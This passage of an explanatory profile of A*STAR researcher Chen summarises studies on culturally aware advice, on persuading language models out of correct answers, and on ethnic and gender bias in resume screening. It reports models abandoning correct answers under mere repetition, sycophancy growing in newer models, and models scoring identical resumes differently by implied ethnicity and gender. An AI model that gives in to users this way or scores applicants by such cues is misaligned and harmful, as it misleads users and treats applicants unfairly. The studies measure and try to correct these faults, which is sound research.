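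Telling a model to answer as an expert raised scores in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. The average gain for Singapore was 3.8 points. The models may therefore already contain some of the knowledge, and a better prompt may be enough to draw it out, but prompting closes little of the gap.

### CultureConverse: advice over several turns

A model might interpret a culture's expressions correctly and still give poor advice to someone from that culture. CultureConverse tests models' advice with 288,905 simulated conversations set in ten East and Southeast Asian regions. The simulated users have 58 identities, such as Singaporean Chinese Buddhist or Taoist, combined with three age groups and two genders.

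In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants a hotel to host a tea ceremony on the morning of his child's wedding. The researchers' program writes the scenario, drawing on Wikipedia and a list of 962 taboos, and then divides it into three to five stages so that the user reveals the details gradually. The father first asks what he should get in writing from the hotel. He doesn't mention until his third message that he will bring incense, which raises a fire safety problem.

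The assistant under test receives only the conversation. A second language model, the judge, also receives a hidden list of taboos, safety rules and signs of success, and scores the assistant from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In this case, a good answer includes a short checklist and a written clause on which rituals the hotel permits, while advice to ignore the fire rules would count as a violation.

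Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on 14,610 conversations each. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 4.28, and Mistral Small the lowest, 3.25. GPT-5.4 was best at avoiding violations, with none in 91% of its conversations.

The winner, GPT-5 mini, also played the user and acted as judge, which is an obvious problem. The researchers had 42 people from the relevant regions rate 1,250 conversations. On a five-point scale, the judge came within one point of their consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people came that close to each other 87.5% of the time, though one point is a generous margin. The people also rated conversations from the training set, in which the assistant had been given the hidden information, so their ratings don't show whether GPT-5 mini favours its own style over a rival's.

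The other 274,295 conversations are for training. The team trained two small models on 27,860 of them with perfect scores. Llama 3.1's average rose from 3.03 to 3.10 in English and from 2.46 to 2.55 in local languages. In English it became more helpful but slightly less honest. The SEA-LION model improved even less. Tan and colleagues call this a proof of feasibility, which is a fair description because the average gains were less than a tenth of a point.

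### Does culture have an answer key?

A serious objection to all such tests is that people who share a culture disagree about it. A benchmark needs correct answers, so its makers have to decide, for example, what a Thai Buddhist would consider proper. A model could then score well by learning the stereotype and give worse advice to everyone who doesn't fit it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call cultural essentialism.

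RegioZH avoids much of the problem by asking the narrower question of what an expression means. Native speakers can mostly agree on that, even if they disagree about how to run a wedding. Their agreement has limits, since people matched the answer key only about 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues describe the questions as a sample that does not cover all the variation within a region.

CultureConverse instead withholds the user's identity from the assistant, so the assistant has to work from what the user says and asks for. It also divides countries into smaller groups and grades practical help, which is closer to real use than a quiz on customs. But the judge still has a list of taboos chosen to suit the user's identity, and a language model wrote the user's lines. If GPT-5 mini stereotypes Malaysian Chinese fathers, the same stereotype can shape both what such a user says and how the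 judge grades the reply.

The design therefore responds well to the complaint that cultural tests measure trivia, but less well to the charge of stereotyping. Tan and colleagues suggest adding review panels from each region and some conversations written by people. These additions would better address stereotyping, because members of a community could remove a taboo that few of them still observe.

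## What has she found and said about whether AI can be trusted?

Chen describes her current focus as AI safety, AI governance and how AI is changing work and learning. Her most detailed results on trust come from two joint studies. One tested whether a user can argue a language model out of a correct answer, and the other tested whether models treat job applicants differently by ethnicity and gender. Bryan Tan, a doctoral student at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, was first author of both studies and of CultureConverse.

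### The aims of the ethics and trust group

A\*STAR's unsigned description of the group that Chen leads at CFAR divides its work into five areas:

- what values a model has learned, and how it should act when values conflict
- how people can work with AI without losing the judgement they need to oversee it
- how to measure robustness, fairness and privacy
- how to find weaknesses in AI agents, which take actions by themselves, and limit what they can do
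- how to turn ethical principles into requirements that an auditor can check

The description consists mostly of research questions. Some are technical, such as how to audit a model when the auditor can't inspect its training data. Others are more political, such as who should set priorities when a system can't be as accurate, fair and private as people would like, and how to keep outcomes under human control. The group also asks how people and AI systems change each other's values through persuasion. Chen and Zhengyuan Liu began working on persuasion while still at I2R.

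### Arguing with a model

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called DuET-PD in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. It measures both gullibility, when a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and stubbornness, when a model keeps a wrong answer after the user has corrected it.

The team took 1,300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of professional and academic knowledge, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, choosing questions with a single safe answer. They kept half for testing. The test works as follows:

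1. The model answers a question. If it is right, the simulated user will argue for a plausible wrong answer. If it is wrong, the user will argue for the correct one.
2. The user states the other answer as fact and adds an argument. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the arguments in advance, using six techniques that include evidence, expert opinion and appeals to emotion. In a seventh version, the user simply repeats the claim.
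3. The program asks the original question again and records the answer. It leaves this check out of the conversation history.
4. The user tries twice more, with a check after each attempt.

GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and 27.32% after three rounds of misleading arguments. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases, but that is a percentage of all the questions, including those it first got wrong. It abandoned 51.08% of its initially correct answers.

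Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, abandoned 96.65% of its correct answers on the knowledge questions. It also accepted 98.74% of valid corrections, but it agreed with nearly everything else too, so the high rate isn't evidence of open-mindedness. GPT-4o accepted only 85.32%, and the team argues from this that more capable models become less willing to accept corrections. The argument is weak on these questions, because GPT-4o was far better than Llama at telling good corrections from bad ones.

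GPT-4o's results on the safety questions are better evidence that it resists changing its answers, whether they are right or wrong. It gave up only 12.47% of its correct answers and accepted only 26.33% of valid corrections.

Users often didn't need a good argument to change a model's answer. Across both sets of questions, simple repetition made the seven open models abandon 76.02% of their correct answers, and none of the six techniques had a larger effect. Content had somewhat more effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which gave up 32.21% of correct answers under repetition and 40.93% when the user offered supposed evidence.

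The team also found signs of growing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In all three families where they compared an older open model with its successor, the newer one was more easily misled. On safety questions, for example, the share of correct answers that Alibaba's Qwen abandoned rose from 44.08% to 75.06%. The team suggests that training on human preferences may have rewarded agreeableness, but they didn't test this, and three pairs of small models are weak evidence of a trend. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are of little use for judging how often current models give in.

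The simulated user is also limited. Its arguments are written in advance, so it never responds to the model's reasons. Nobody systematically checked whether people would find those arguments persuasive.

### Why training only for resistance fails

To correct the problem, the team used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same conversation and makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the better replies. At each round, the team used one pair to reward a good reply to the user's argument and another to reward the correct answer afterwards.

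The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One, "Resist", learned to reject misleading arguments. The other, "Holistic", also learned from conversations in which the user was right and the better reply accepted the correction. For comparison, they told the original model to think critically, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by errors.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted |
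|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.16% | 71.65% | 96.65% | 98.74% |
| With cautious instruction | 81.05% | 87.34% | 94.77% | 98.60% |
| Resist | 0.67% | 1.22% | 6.57% | 14.35% |
| Holistic | 13.98% | 70.33% | 73.54% | 89.44% |

The Resist model almost never gave up a correct safety answer, but it also almost never accepted a correction. The user was always wrong in its training conversations, so it could succeed by rejecting every argument regardless of merit. Adding conversations in which the user was right stopped this from working.

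With holistic training, the model still answered 76.54% of safety questions correctly after misleading arguments, up from 4.21%. It accepted corrections about as often as before, but that figure comes from only about 50 questions, because the trained model got 89% of the safety questions right at the first attempt.

The remedy did much less on knowledge questions. Accuracy under misleading arguments rose from 1.25% to 9.93%, and the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers. One likely reason is that training also taught the model which answers were safe, raising its initial score on safety questions from 72% to 89%, but hardly changed its initial score on knowledge questions. A model that is unsure of a fact is more likely to adopt a confident user's answer.

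### Hiring without names

Employers who screen resumes with language models can remove names to reduce discrimination, but the languages, hobbies and voluntary work on a resume may still suggest who the applicant is. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details affect a model's decisions.

They collected 100 Singapore job descriptions in 20 occupations, excluding any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a neutral resume with minor weaknesses, so that a model could raise the resume's score as well as lower it. The researchers then kept the qualifications the same and added a section of details associated with men or women from one of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. Volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay applicant, and building custom PCs suggested a man. They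 made five versions of each resume for each of the eight groups, for a total of 4,000 variants, or 4,100 resumes including the neutral originals.

Models could easily predict the applicant's ethnicity and gender, with F-measures of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender, out of a possible 1. Languages revealed ethnicity. When the researchers removed them along with the other details, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130, but it stayed at about 0.97 when languages were the only detail left. Predictions of gender depended more on activities, volunteering and hobbies.

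The team then tested 18 models in two ways. In the comparison test, a model chose between a variant and the neutral resume for the same job, or declared a tie. Each pair appeared in both orders. A fair model would give every group a win rate of 50%. In the scoring test, a model rated each resume from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often at least one resume from each group received the highest score for a job. Since all the resumes for a job had the same qualifications, every group should have received the top score every time.

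The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the test and the prompt. Chinese men most often ranked first. Indian applicants did worst in the comparison test and Malay women in the scoring test. The order was similar enough across models that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the lowest ranks go disproportionately to Malay and Indian women. That fits the scoring test, where men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. But in the comparison test, Malay and Indian women ranked above men of their own ethnic group.

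In the scoring test, every resume should have tied, but on average a group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs. Irrelevant details therefore changed scores far more than the gap between groups would suggest. For an individual applicant, this inconsistency could matter more than the bias.

Asking models to explain their decisions didn't help. The average gap rose slightly in both tests, from 6.5 to 7.2 points and from 6.3 to 7.2, but some models improved and the overall trend was not statistically significant. This is good evidence against relying on explanations to reduce bias, but it doesn't show that they make bias worse.

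Some of the details may be relevant to the job. A robotics club, for example, could indicate technical interest. Against this, the researchers point out that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also ran a check in which only the stated language differed, and the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried, so hobbies can't be the whole explanation. Language could still be relevant to the job, though, because an employer in a country where about three-quarters of people are Chinese might value Mandarin without asking for it.

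The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, and real resumes are usually less clear-cut. The "Indian" resumes used Tamil and Tamil-Hindu associations, so they don't represent Singapore's other South Asian communities. For these reasons, Tan and colleagues present the gaps as a measure of how vulnerable models are to such cues, not as an estimate of real discrimination. The 32 volunteers judged whether resumes were realistic and guessed applicants' backgrounds, but they didn't choose whom to hire. The study therefore can't show whether a model is more or less biased than a human recruiter.

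### What Chen has said in public

Chen's fullest public comments on trust are about persuasion. In A\*STAR Research's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion*, published on 26 August 2026, she said that models are prone to sycophancy because developers design them to assist users. She also warned that the opposite fault, rejecting valid corrections, could cause disastrous decisions in legal analysis or medical triage. A good model, she said, should "hold its ground when it's right, and concede gracefully when it's wrong".

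She said sycophancy has grown because developers put helpfulness and ease of use ahead of truth and safety, though the study qualifies this explanation with "possibly". She also said the training remedy shows that models can learn to resist misleading arguments and still accept corrections. The safety results support her, but the article gives the rise from 4.21% to 76.54% without mentioning that it applies only to safety questions, so readers could easily overestimate the remedy.

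Her earlier statements were mostly about education and language. In *Inclusive AI for Language Learning*, the abstract of an August keynote, Chen (2023) argued that bringing the benefits of language technology to more people would take substantial work. She wanted educational software to serve more languages and age groups, offer different ways of interacting, and account for disagreement among human assessors. A month later, in A\*STAR Research's *Talking points* (2023), she said her team wanted to make sure children could still learn Malay and Tamil, minority languages in Singapore.

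In the same article, she argued that software should help students discover their own mistakes. Her team was working on a virtual tutor that would emphasise part of its spoken feedback to draw a student's attention to an error. Chen believed this would work better than stating the mistake outright, because the student takes a more active part, but she cited no trial to support this.

Two views that are easy to mistake for Chen's belong to other people. In A\*STAR's 2025 article on SeaEval, her co-authors Bin Wang and Zhengyuan Liu spoke of AI creating a more connected and inclusive world. CFAR's director, Tsang, argued for balancing privacy with personalisation in *Balancing Privacy and Personalisation are Key* (about December 2023). He worried that models could store confidential information from one user and reveal it to another. His article mentions Chen only for her tutoring software.

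Chen has, however, co-written a paper on personalisation, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalised Alignment*, accepted at EMNLP 2026. It examines reward models, which score possible answers by how well they suit a user. According to A\*STAR's summary, a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers is a poor guide to whether it will help a language model produce personalised ones. For language models with at least three billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that used reward models.

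In these interviews, articles and abstracts, Chen gives no view on catastrophic risk or on how governments should regulate AI. She says AI is changing work and learning "at rapid speed and scale", but doesn't say whether development should slow down. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Language Models Running Wild* (2022) covers regulation at length, but the calls for public scrutiny come from Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy researcher at the University of Michigan. The article quotes Chen only on how a language model predicts the next words.
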